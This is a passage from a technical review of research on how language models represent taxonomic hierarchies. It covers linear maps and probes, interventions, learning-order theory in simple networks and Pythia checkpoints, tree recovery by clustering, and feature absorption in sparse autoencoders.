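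In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Masaki Sakata and colleagues looked for directions relevant to hierarchy rather than comparing whole vectors. They used hierarchies of locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. Some entries, such as "Babe Ruth", span several tokens and so have no unembedding of their own. The location hierarchy uses "part of" relations (Osaka is part of Japan) rather than "is a" relations, so the organism hierarchy is the closest match to WordNet's taxonomy.

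Sakata and colleagues kept only the relations that the model could pick out in a multiple-choice question with five options, so their results concern how a model represents facts it already knows. Some lucky guesses must have passed this filter. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 389 of the 461 organisms on the lowest level, but only 1,959 of the 4,464 research topics. If the model guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, lucky guesses would make up about 5 percent of the organisms kept and 32 percent of the topics.

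For each level of each hierarchy, they then estimated how the model gets from a child to its parent. Let s be the vector at the last token of "dolphin" in one layer, and let o be the average vector over the tokens of its parent, "Cetacea", in a later layer. For Llama 3.1 8B these were layers 12 and 21 of 32. The computation that leads from s to o is not linear, but close to any particular s it is approximately linear, much as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. The Jacobian is the table of slopes at that point, showing how much each entry of o changes when one entry of s changes slightly. Averaging the Jacobians of eight examples gives a matrix W, and with a constant b the approximation is

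o ≈ Ws + b

Sakata and colleagues ran this map backwards to find out what a child of a given parent should look like:

v = W†(o − b)

Here W† is a low-rank inverse of W. If W shrinks some direction to a hundredth of its length, an exact inverse would multiply any error in that direction by 100. W† therefore inverts only the strongest directions, 160 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, and sets the rest to zero. Each parent's concept vector is the average of v over examples with that parent, rescaled to length 1. A new child was assigned to the parent whose concept vector had the largest inner product with the child's vector.

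The maps were trained on some main branches of each hierarchy and tested on others. For locations, for example, the training examples came from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test examples came from Asia and Africa. The map can still produce a concept vector for Japan, because it starts from the model's own vector for the name "Japan".

### How well the maps work

Sakata and colleagues compared their maps with two simpler methods. The first averages the vectors of a parent's known children. The second, a linear support vector machine, separates the children of different parents with the flat boundary that has the widest margin. It can't predict a parent absent from its training data, so they included some of the test data in its training, which should have helped it.

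The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy is the share of children assigned to the right parent. Causality is the share of cases in which editing the child's vector made the model prefer a different parent.

| Domain | Accuracy: averaging | Support vector machine | Linear map | Causality: averaging | Support vector machine | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
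| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The linear map does best in every column pair, but the accuracies are hard to judge on their own because they average over levels with very different chance rates. If the only candidates are the parents in the test branches, a random guess between Asia and Africa is right half the time, while one among all their countries is nearly always wrong. Sakata and colleagues also chose the layers and rank that gave the best average of accuracy and causality, and they mention no separate data for making that choice. This probably raises the scores somewhat, and it makes a comparison with Nava and Wyart's untuned layers unfair.

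The method finds categories at each level using a separate map, and its errors show that nothing makes the answers consistent across levels. The lowest-level map put the Chinese city of Leping in India, while the next map correctly put it in Eastern Asia. For "dolphin", the method first predicted Cetacea, which is correct, and then fish.

### Changing the model's answer

To test whether the model uses these directions, Sakata and colleagues edited its residual stream while it worked. For a prompt such as "Paris is part of", they changed the vector h at the last token of "Paris" to

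h + β‖h‖ (v_Germany − v_France)

where β sets the strength of the edit and ‖h‖ scales it to the size of the vector. They did this in every layer, and counted a success if "Germany" then became more likely than "France". Because the filter had removed the facts that the model got wrong, the success rate without an edit should be close to zero.

In the reported examples, the edit made the model treat Silvassa, a city in India, as a city in Japan, and the baseball player Hank Aaron as a soccer player. The model still treated LeBron James as a basketball player after an edit meant to make him a tennis player.

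Success also varies a lot between models. On the examples that all four models passed, accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 and causality from 0.12 to 0.75. Qwen3 14B, the largest model, often had low causality, and Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations behind its predictions may not be linear. Their results with another prompt suggest a different explanation. The main experiments used a multiple-choice prompt, in which the model reads a list of options between the edited word and the answer. The other prompt consists of short "is a" sentences. The next table shows the results for organisms.

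| Model | Accuracy, "is a" sentences | Causality, multiple choice | Causality, "is a" sentences | Causality of averaging, "is a" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Causality for Qwen3 14B rises from 0.12 to 0.47 when only the prompt changes, so the low figure can't be a fixed property of how the model represents organisms. With this prompt, the simple average of the children's vectors also works better than the linear map in that model, so the linear map's advantage in the earlier table doesn't hold for every model and prompt.

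The edits show that these vectors can affect the output, but not which layer matters, because Sakata and colleagues edited all the layers. The edits also don't show whether they make the model treat Paris as a German city or only make the word "Germany" more likely. A stricter test would check whether the edited model names German as the language of Paris and still places the city in Europe. Park and colleagues' functional account has a similar requirement, but Sakata and colleagues don't measure side effects or the angles between parents and children.

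### Separate subspaces with a similar shape

Accuracy and causality were highest when W† kept about 150 to 250 of the 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions in the models' vectors. This is a small part of the space, but it is comparable to the number of categories. Llama's location data contain 168 countries and similar territories, and a simplex with one corner for each would need 167 dimensions.

The five domains use largely different subspaces. Sakata and colleagues measured the overlap between domains with the same formula as g(k) and found it consistently lower than the overlap within a domain. When they applied one domain's maps to another, accuracy often remained fairly high, but causality fell sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never worked. A direction can thus help a probe find the right answer even if editing along it doesn't change the model's answer.

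The high accuracy across domains is a reason for caution. A map fitted to persons presumably contains little about places, so if it can match cities to countries, the match may depend mostly on a general resemblance between the vectors for "Osaka" and "Japan". *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this interpretation with similar maps for 47 relations. For example, the maps for the inside and outside colour of a fruit each reproduced the model's output only about 30 percent of the time, and did about as well when swapped. The study concludes that such maps mostly extract broad properties, such as a colour or a country, rather than a specific relation. Linearity also isn't peculiar to hierarchies, since *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) finds that models encode relations in a largely linear way, with tense among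 the clearest cases.

Sakata and colleagues argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape even though their subspaces differ. Plots of the main directions show clusters for the major branches, and words within a cluster often differ mainly in depth. To compare shapes without matching individual words, they used persistent homology, which grows a ball around each point and records the sizes at which clusters merge and loops appear or close. The average distance between these records was 1.88 for pairs of hierarchical domains and 4.87 for a hierarchical domain paired with a set of nouns from ordinary text.

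This comparison processes the two kinds of data differently. The hierarchical points are concept vectors that have been passed through a low-rank inverse, averaged over examples and rescaled to length 1. The nouns are vectors taken directly from the model, and Sakata and colleagues mention no rescaling for them. Persistent homology depends on the distances between points, so the processing alone could make the hierarchical domains resemble one another. Passing arbitrary groups of nouns through the same steps would give a fairer baseline.

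### What a probe can and cannot show

A probe may score well because the network represents a category, or because the probe has memorized each word's label. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to distinguish these cases. A control task gives each word a random label, so that "owl" might always be red and "pike" always blue. If a probe learns the random labels as easily as the real categories, it can memorize words, and its accuracy on the real categories is weak evidence that the network represents them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real categories minus its accuracy on the random labels.

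Testing on new words serves much the same purpose, because training on some words doesn't help predict random labels for others. Sakata and colleagues' maps are well protected against memorization, since each uses eight examples and is tested on other branches. However, they don't report a control with shuffled parents, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from general resemblance.

Even when tested on new words, a probe for hypernymy could succeed through a shortcut, by recognizing that two words are related and that one of them is more general, as classifiers for word vectors do. Diera and Scherp tested this partly by reversing word order. They put 1,000 WordNet pairs for each relation into sentences like "The word animal relates to dog", using different words for training and testing. Then they swapped the two words and exchanged the labels for hypernymy and hyponymy. A probe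 that ignored word order would give both versions the same answer, so a high score on one would mean a low score on the other.

| Model | Hypernymy, original | Hypernymy, reversed | Hyponymy, original | Hyponymy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

In Llama, both relations remain fairly easy to recognize after the reversal, so its hidden vectors contain information about the direction of "is a". Symmetric word counts alone can't supply that information. But the probe could still be combining word order with how general each word is, and the large drop for hyponymy suggests that the probe hasn't learned a clean rule for direction.

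Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that later layers use it. Interventions can test whether they do. Diera and Scherp also changed the sparse autoencoder features that had the largest weights in their probe, but they measured the effect on the probe. Changing the inputs with the largest weights in a linear probe is bound to change its output, so they make no claim about the model's predictions.

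*Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) studied property inheritance, the inference that if all birds have some property, owls have it too. It used interventions to find the subspaces behind such inferences in four models. These subspaces reflected both taxonomy and similarity, and similarity also explained many of the models' mistakes. A successful intervention is therefore not enough to show that a model uses the "is a" relation rather than similarity.

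### Trees that exist only in the prompt

Word statistics can't explain a hierarchy that first appears in the prompt. Dawes and colleagues described small binary trees in a prompt, numbered the nodes at random, and asked the model for the shortest path between two nodes. Nothing in the training text makes node 5 the parent of node 2, so the model has to infer the tree from the prompt.

Their probes read tree distance and depth from the vectors at the node numbers in the model's final answer. In a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probes did best in layers 25 to 35 and did better on paths the model had got right. Probes trained on trees with one or two levels below the root also recovered distance in trees with three or four. Depth transferred poorly, with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3.

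But the distance probe may be detecting each node's position in the answer rather than the structure of the tree. On a shortest path through a tree, the distance between two nodes equals the number of steps between them in the answer, so vectors that recorded only position would still give the right distance. This would also explain why distance transferred so much better than depth. Position can't explain everything, because half the problems asked for a route through three nodes, where the path can turn back on itself. The baseline doesn't settle the question, because Dawes and colleagues shuffled the correct nodes instead of controlling for position.

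Removing the six dimensions the probes found lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions with the most variation in the model's written reasoning. The subspace clearly matters for the task, but this comparison doesn't show that it matters because of hierarchy. On arithmetic word problems, removing the distance subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for removing random directions. For a chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points, respectively.

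### Changing the use without changing the vectors

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven language models with versions trained further on images and text. This is the most direct comparison between static vectors and their use.

They first applied Park and colleagues' transformation to the unembeddings and compared the similarities between concepts with distances in WordNet. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.43 for every model, and training on images hardly changed it. The similarities before and after that training had a correlation of at least 0.95. In most pairs, the two models also did about equally well on direct questions like "Is it true that a cat is an animal?".

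The differences appeared when a question required using the taxonomy without asking about it directly. For example, a text might describe a dog on a surfboard and then ask whether there are any mammals in the scene. In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on images did better, although the test contained only text. Qin and colleagues then examined the internal representations of one pair, based on Qwen2.5. In most layers, the model was more likely to answer correctly when the vector for "dog" in the description was closer to the vector for "mammals" in the question than to those for wrong categories such as "fruits". This link was often stronger in the version trained on images. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that the similarity produces the answer.

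*Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) kept a language model frozen and trained only a projector, which turns an image encoder's output into input vectors for the language model. The combined system could apply hypernyms to pictures even without training on hypernyms for images. That knowledge must have come from the language model, which can use it without the object's name in the prompt. However, the projector may have learned to place a picture of a dog near the input embedding of "dog", in which case the static vectors would still contribute.

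### One finding or two

If the static geometry of words continued through the layers, the eigenvectors in Sakata and colleagues' subspaces should match Nava and Wyart's predictions. Nobody has reported this comparison. A researcher could make it by computing g(k) on the same single-token organism names for the unembeddings, the complete layer-12 vectors, and the layer-12 vectors projected onto the map's 160 dimensions. If the projection restored the alignment, the weak result in the middle layers would mostly be due to unrelated information. The test should use words from branches that weren't used to fit the map, and the projection should produce better alignment than random subspaces of the same size.

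For now it makes more sense to treat the static geometry of words and the relation that the model computes in context as separate findings. The static geometry appears clearly in the unembeddings, and word counts can largely reproduce it. The model computes the relation in context for names of several tokens and, to some extent, for trees it has never seen. Qin and colleagues show that training can improve the use of a taxonomy while leaving the static geometry almost unchanged. The two are probably connected, since a model that has to relate "dog" to "mammals" can start from vectors that are already similar. But Nava and Wyart's theory explains only the static geometry, and the evidence from hidden layers doesn't yet show whether the later computation preserves the order from broad to fine or the right angles that Park and colleagues predict.

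## Whether broad distinctions are learned before fine ones

The eigenvalues rank a tree's splits from broad to fine, but they describe vectors after training. A network could develop all the splits at the same pace and still end up with a larger split between plants and animals than between birds and fish. The order of learning therefore needs a separate explanation and separate evidence. Developmental psychologists have asked the same question about children, who generally distinguish broad kinds of things before finer ones.

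### A network that learns the properties of things

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derive this order for a very simple network. It receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce the item's properties, such as flying. The output is W₂W₁x, where x marks the item and W₁ and W₂ are two layers of weights. Training starts from small random weights and changes them gradually to reduce the squared error. This table is adapted from their example:

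| Item | grows | moves | has roots | flies | swims | has bark | has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As in the centred table for bird, fish, flower and tree, one dimension of the singular value decomposition separates animals from plants (singular value 1.73), and two others make the finer distinctions (singular value 1 each). Because this table isn't centred, there is also a first dimension (singular value 2.65) that has the same value for all four items.

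During training, the strength a of each dimension rises from nearly zero to its singular value s. In a network with two layers, a is the product of a weight in each layer, and the error changes each weight in proportion to the other. Small weights therefore grow slowly at first and then faster and faster, until a approaches s:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Here τ is a unit of time set by the learning rate. The solution is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. If a starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of s is approximately

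t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

A network with one layer follows τ db/dt = s − b instead and takes time τ ln(s/ε). The singular value s appears only inside the logarithm, so all dimensions develop at almost the same time. With ε = 0.001, the two-layer network takes 4.3τ to learn the difference between animals and plants and 6.9τ to learn the difference between canary and salmon. The next table gives each dimension's strength as a share of its final value.

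| Time | Two layers, animal/plant | Two layers, canary/salmon | One layer, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 2% | 1% | 63% |
| 2τ | 37% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 95% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

Because of the delay between the two curves, the network can temporarily assign a property to an item that lacks it. If it had learned the first two dimensions completely and the others not at all, it would give "flies" a value of 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon. The salmon's value would rise and then fall back to zero during training, although no training example links salmon with flying. Saxe and colleagues compare this error with children's claims that worms have bones. They prove that a one-layer network never makes such temporary errors.

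Saxe and colleagues also show that broad distinctions have the largest singular values whenever properties spread down an evolutionary tree with occasional random changes. Other data can reverse the order. If categories on one level have negative similarity, meaning that their properties tend to be opposites, the distinctions on that level become stronger and those above it become weaker. They suggest this as one reason people learn names like "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". They add that naming studies usually involve older children, so the studies need not contradict a broad-first order in infants, and that some names are more frequent than others.

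### From lists of properties to text

The canary's properties come from a list that somebody prepared. A language model has only text, in which "canary" may occur near "sings" but also near "coal". In word2vec-style training, other words take the place of the properties, and Karkada and colleagues found that the mathematics is nearly the same. When their simplified model starts from very small vectors, it learns the eigenvectors of M* one after another, and the loss falls in steps. Each eigenvector's contribution to the vectors grows along a sigmoid and is about half complete at

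tₖ = (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/v₀)

where λₖ is the eigenvalue and v₀ the starting size of the contribution. Applied to the organism tree of seven words with v₀ = 0.001, the formula gives a time of 2.3 for the top scaling mode, 2.9 for the split between plants and animals, and 4.2 for the two finer splits.

Karkada and colleagues trained both the simplified model and real word2vec on Wikipedia, and the singular values of the two sets of vectors grew in a qualitatively similar way. This comparison covers the whole vocabulary rather than any taxonomy.

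That difference matters because the times above assume that the seven words are the entire vocabulary. In a real vocabulary, training learns the eigenvectors of the full matrix, whose leading ones represent topics. A split within one tree is spread over many of these eigenvectors, and its final strength is the average of their eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the split lies along each. The broad split has the higher average, which favours early learning but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that the split between plants and animals lies entirely along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 2.7, and that a tenth of the split between hen and hawk lies along a farming topic with eigenvalue 10. If the rest of the finer split lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.89, its average is only 1.8, but the topic supplies more than half of its final strength. Training would learn the topic first, so hen and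 hawk would begin to separate before plants and animals did.

The order also depends on the loss. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, a weighted square loss made a simplified language model learn all its singular dimensions at once. A loss can also give particular words more weight. In the organism tree, if errors on pairs formed from "bird" and "fish" count twice as much, the split between them develops twice as fast, although the tree and the final vectors stay the same. Karkada and colleagues chose weights that cancel the effect of word frequency, but a language model trains more on common words.

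### Early structure in transformers

These results may carry over to the early training of language models. In their 2026 paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones. If M* describes the first stage of training, the splits should appear in the vectors early.

Researchers can study the order in which a model learns distinctions because some developers publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They usually use the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues followed the unembedding vectors of Pythia-160M through its 143,000 training steps. For each of 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, they trained a probe on two-thirds of the vectors and tested it on the rest.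 The median accuracy, with members and non-members weighted equally, rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. Most of the rise came very early. For 33 of the categories, the largest gain was between steps 128 and 1,000, and all 35 met the criterion for being decodable by step 1,000.

He and colleagues included good controls. By step 1,000, every category outperformed 95 percent of the comparisons using random sets of matched tokens and shuffled labels. From step 512 onward, the median also exceeded that of a probe given only properties such as a token's frequency and length. The early rise did not change when they kept variants like "dog" and "Dog" on the same side of the train-test split.

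The probes therefore detect something about meaning or grammar, but probably not only taxonomy. WordNet has 26 broad categories for nouns, so at least nine of the 35 must belong to verbs or other parts of speech. A probe for animals could get a fair part of its score by recognizing nouns. This would agree with *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018), which found that recurrent language models learn parts of speech before topics. It would also fit Zhao and Thrampoulidis's finding that the leading dimensions in simple stories separate verbs from other words.

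More importantly, all 35 categories are broad, so the experiment can't show whether finer ones come later. The published checkpoints may also be too far apart. In the organism tree, the finer splits take about 1.4 times as long as the broad one. Between steps 128 and 1,000, the step number roughly doubles from one Pythia checkpoint to the next. A model could separate plants from animals and then birds from fish between two checkpoints, and the two splits would seem to appear together.

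### Orhan and colleagues' test of category size

An appendix to *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) directly compares broad and fine categories. The larger study examines when representations of speech sounds, word meanings and sentence structure appear during training. It uses text models (Pythia with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion) and versions of Wav2vec 2.0, which learns from audio by filling in masked parts of a recording.

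They tested all three kinds of structure with the same probe. It looks for a linear map B that makes the squared distance between two internal vectors match a distance from linguistics:

‖(hᵢ − hⱼ)B‖² ≈ dᵢⱼ

For word meanings, d is the number of links between two nouns in WordNet. For sentences, d is the number of links in the grammatical tree, and for vowels, it is the number of differences in how speakers produce them. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true distances on test data. The WordNet test used 35,352 nouns and held out about a fifth of every category.

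With 200 dimensions, the probe reached a correlation of 0.29 on WordNet distances in Pythia-1.4B and 0.41 in Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.81 and 0.82 on grammatical trees. With only two dimensions, it placed the largest WordNet categories well but not the finer branches. This resembles the order of the spectrum, but any two-dimensional map fitted to a large tree must lose detail.

The audio model learned speech sounds first, then a weak form of word meaning, then sentence structure, and each stage took roughly ten times as much training data as the one before. Orhan and colleagues consider the order of the last two stages unresolved. The model scored only about 0.1 for word meaning, and models trained on music or French scored almost as well on English nouns. The researchers attribute most of the score to sound, since terms that are close in WordNet, such as "dog" and "hunting dog", can also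 share a word and so sound alike.

To test the order of learning within a taxonomy, Orhan and colleagues defined a category as a synset together with everything below it, so that "carnivore" includes all dogs and cats. They then measured how well a word's five nearest neighbours predicted its categories at each checkpoint. Large categories did not emerge before small ones. For example, the main groups of mammals, such as primates, rodents and carnivores, did not separate before dogs and cats did within the carnivores. Orhan and colleagues conclude that the prediction from simple networks, that broad distinctions are learned first, failed.

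But this result may not apply to language models trained on text. Orhan and colleagues don't name the model behind the chart of emergence times. The chart covers about 400 checkpoints, whereas the published series for a Pythia model has 154, so the data probably come from an audio model. If so, many of its categories may have emerged because their names sound alike, which has little to do with how broad the categories are.

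The nearest-neighbour test also has trouble distinguishing the levels. Suppose dogs form one tight cluster and cats another, and the two clusters are no closer to each other than to the birds. The nearest neighbours of "beagle" are then other dogs, which are also carnivores, so the model passes the test for both "dog" and "carnivore". A model that learned the finest categories first would therefore appear to learn every level at once. The result doesn't show that the levels develop together, but it still counts against a strict broad-first order, because a model that separated carnivores from rodents before it separated dogs from cats would have done well on "carnivore" first.

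### Frequency, size and thresholds

A clear broad-first result would need careful interpretation too, because several other causes can produce one.

Word frequency could also affect which distinctions are learned first. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared checkpoints of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. Both models' vocabulary vectors soon reflected meaning and grammar, but frequent words and function words such as "the" settled faster than rare words, whose vectors kept some resemblance to their random starting values. If the general words in a tree are more common than the specific ones, the upper levels will become organized first regardless of the eigenvalues. But frequency can also delay the broad levels, since "dog" is probably more common than "mammal".

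The number of words in each group has a similar effect. If every word's vector contains the same amount of random error early in training, the difference between the averages of 50 animals and 50 plants has only a fifth as much error as the difference between the averages of two birds and two fish. A test would then detect the broad distinction sooner, even if the two distinctions were equally large and developed at the same rate.

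The third problem is how to define "learned". One possible definition is that a distinction is learned when its strength passes 0.5. In the one-layer network above, the distinction between animals and plants passes 0.5 at 0.34τ, and the distinction between canary and salmon passes it at 0.69τ. The broad distinction passes first only because its final strength is larger; both reach any given fraction of their final strength at the same time. Measuring when each distinction reaches half of its own final strength avoids this mistake.

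He and colleagues found that a model's internal vectors can contain information before its unembeddings can express it, which complicates any test based on the model's answers. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's preference between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. In small models, raising the learning rate for the unembeddings alone made them develop earlier and closed a similar gap sooner. If a model says that a dog is an animal before it can say that a dog is a carnivore, the delay could come from the unembeddings for those words.

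Nava and Wyart's fifteen-word trees would make a better test. At each checkpoint, a researcher could measure how strongly the unembeddings separate the two sides of every split, then find when each split reaches half its final strength. The comparison should use the same number of words at every level, with similar frequencies. Saving a small model every few training steps would solve the problem of widely spaced checkpoints. Training a word2vec-style model on the same text would show the order in which the splits emerge from pair counts alone.

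The functional account is hard to test by the order of learning, because Park and colleagues' requirement concerns the finished vectors and doesn't predict an order. The statistical account predicts one only with assumptions about the loss and the starting weights. If the language model learned the splits in the same order as the word2vec-style model, including the cases where a fine split came before a broad one, that would be much stronger evidence for the statistical account than a general tendency to learn broad splits first.

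## Whether a hierarchy can be recovered without supplying one

Most of the tests so far start from WordNet and measure how well a model's vectors fit it. A harder test is to build a tree from the vectors alone and compare it with WordNet afterwards. If the two match, the taxonomy must be prominent enough in the vectors for an algorithm to find it without labels.

### Clustering words into a tree

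In 1992, Peter Brown and colleagues published a well-known method for clustering words. It starts with each word in its own class and repeatedly merges the two classes whose merger loses the least mutual information between neighbouring classes, which is the PMI of neighbouring classes averaged over all neighbouring pairs in the text. The order of the mergers defines a tree. One class they found consisted mostly of days of the week. Because the method uses only directly adjacent words, many of its classes are partly grammatical, like the sign-pattern clusters of Zhao and Thrampoulidis.

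Agglomerative clustering applies the same bottom-up procedure to any table of similarities, such as this invented one:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| tree | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| fish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

Flower merges with tree, and bird merges with fish, both at a similarity of 0.6. The two pairs then merge at 0.1, the average similarity between members of different pairs, which completes the correct hierarchy.

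Recursive spectral bisection works from the top down. The first eigenvector has the same sign for all four words, so the algorithm divides them by the signs of the second eigenvector, which is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). It then repeats the calculation within each half. If Nava and Wyart are right about the eigenvectors, this procedure should recover any regular tree. It also avoids the problem of tied splits, because the plant split and the animal split can't mix once the plants and animals are in separate tables.

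Agglomerative clustering and bisection can disagree. Suppose the text often mentions birds nesting in trees, which raises the similarity of tree and bird from 0.1 to 0.65. Agglomerative clustering now merges tree with bird first and can't undo the merger. The second eigenvector becomes (0.61, 0.36, −0.36, −0.61), so bisection still separates plants from animals, because it uses all the values in the table at once, whereas the first merger depends on only one. But bisection always makes two groups, even where a node has three children, and in an irregular tree the second eigenvector can mix differences in branch with differences in depth.

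General words are also hard to place. If the list includes "plant", agglomerative clustering puts it beside flower and tree as another leaf, rather than above them as their parent. Bisection can in principle identify the parent. With Nava and Wyart's fitted kernel, the second eigenvector for plant, flower and tree is (0, 0.71, −0.71), and the zero marks plant as the parent. In real data that value would only be close to zero, so someone would have to choose a cut-off.

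### Scoring the tree

A simple way to score a recovered tree is to check which two words it joins first in each triple. In the organism tree, "flower" and "tree" are closer to each other than either is to "bird", so the recovered tree should join those two before it adds "bird". The correct tree gets all four possible triples right. The tree that begins by merging "tree" with "bird" gets only one right, which is worse than the one third expected from guessing. Triples of siblings, such as "mammal", "bird" and "fish", have no correct answer, so the score should leave them out.

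Clustering always merges n words into a single group after n − 1 steps, even if their vectors are random, so getting a tree is not evidence of a hierarchy. The recovered tree should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as the same tree with the words shuffled over its leaves. Shuffling four words that form two pairs produces the correct tree one time in three. For eight words in a balanced tree, it does so one time in 315, so larger trees are a much stronger test.

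The recovered hierarchy also depends on which words are included. The leading directions of M* over a full vocabulary represent topics, so bisecting it would probably separate topics first. A researcher who includes only the names of organisms has already supplied the top of the taxonomy.

### Learning a dictionary

Clustering puts each word in one place. Sparse autoencoders instead describe every internal vector as a combination of features, so a vector for "owl" could contain both an animal feature and a bird feature. For an internal vector x, a basic autoencoder computes

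f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c),  x̂ = Df + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is a latent, which fires when it is above zero. The corresponding column of D is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. The columns together make up the dictionary, which usually has many more directions than x has entries. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

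The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that keeps most latents at zero. TopK versions have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest activations. Researchers supply no labels, and interpret a latent after training by reading the text that activates it.

One way to get a hierarchy is to train several dictionaries of increasing size. Later papers credit *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) with describing feature splitting, in which a broad feature breaks into finer ones as the dictionary grows. A latent for punctuation might be replaced by separate latents for commas, periods and question marks. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) traced feature splitting through dictionaries of 30 to 10,000 latents for a small model trained on children's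 stories. The small dictionaries often captured general concepts, and the large ones tended to divide them into special cases.

The finer latents may not be separate features of the model, although this pattern looks like a taxonomy gaining lower levels. A small dictionary may lack room for them, or a large one may store combinations of features as single entries because that reduces the number of active latents. Bussmann and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues that gives some support to the second explanation. When Leask and colleagues doubled a dictionary's size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The others represented concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

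### Why specific features absorb general ones

Splitting can also be partial, which is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some cases of a general one. They show that the sparsity penalty causes it whenever one feature occurs only when another does.

Suppose that 25 percent of all inputs concern animals, including 5 percent that concern birds. The vector for any other animal is a, and the vector for a bird is a + b, where a and b are perpendicular and have length 1. Two latents, each with a direction of length 1, can reconstruct all these inputs exactly in two different ways:

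| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | a | a |
| Direction of the specific latent | b | (a + b)/√2 |
| Activations for a bird | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Average sum of activations | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 |
| Average number of active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption makes the representation sparser on both measures without reducing accuracy. It's also easy for the encoder to implement. If the general latent responds to a − b, it gives 0 for birds and 1 for other animals. Somebody who saw it fire on dogs, cats and fish might call it an animal latent and never notice that it doesn't fire on birds.

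The saving requires that b occur only with a, because otherwise the combined latent would add a where it doesn't belong. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only with another, absorption appeared. The penalty therefore discourages the latents that Park and colleagues suggested looking for, animal and bird − animal.

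Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using the first letters of words, because the correct answers are certain. One latent in an early layer fired on most words that start with S but not on "short". A second latent fired on variants of "short" and also pointed slightly in the direction for an initial S. Switching off this second latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the answer S, but had no significant effect once they removed its S component. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders.

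Spelling isn't a taxonomy, since "short" isn't a kind of word beginning with S the way an owl is a kind of bird. But the mechanism requires only nesting, so it should affect animal and bird the same way.

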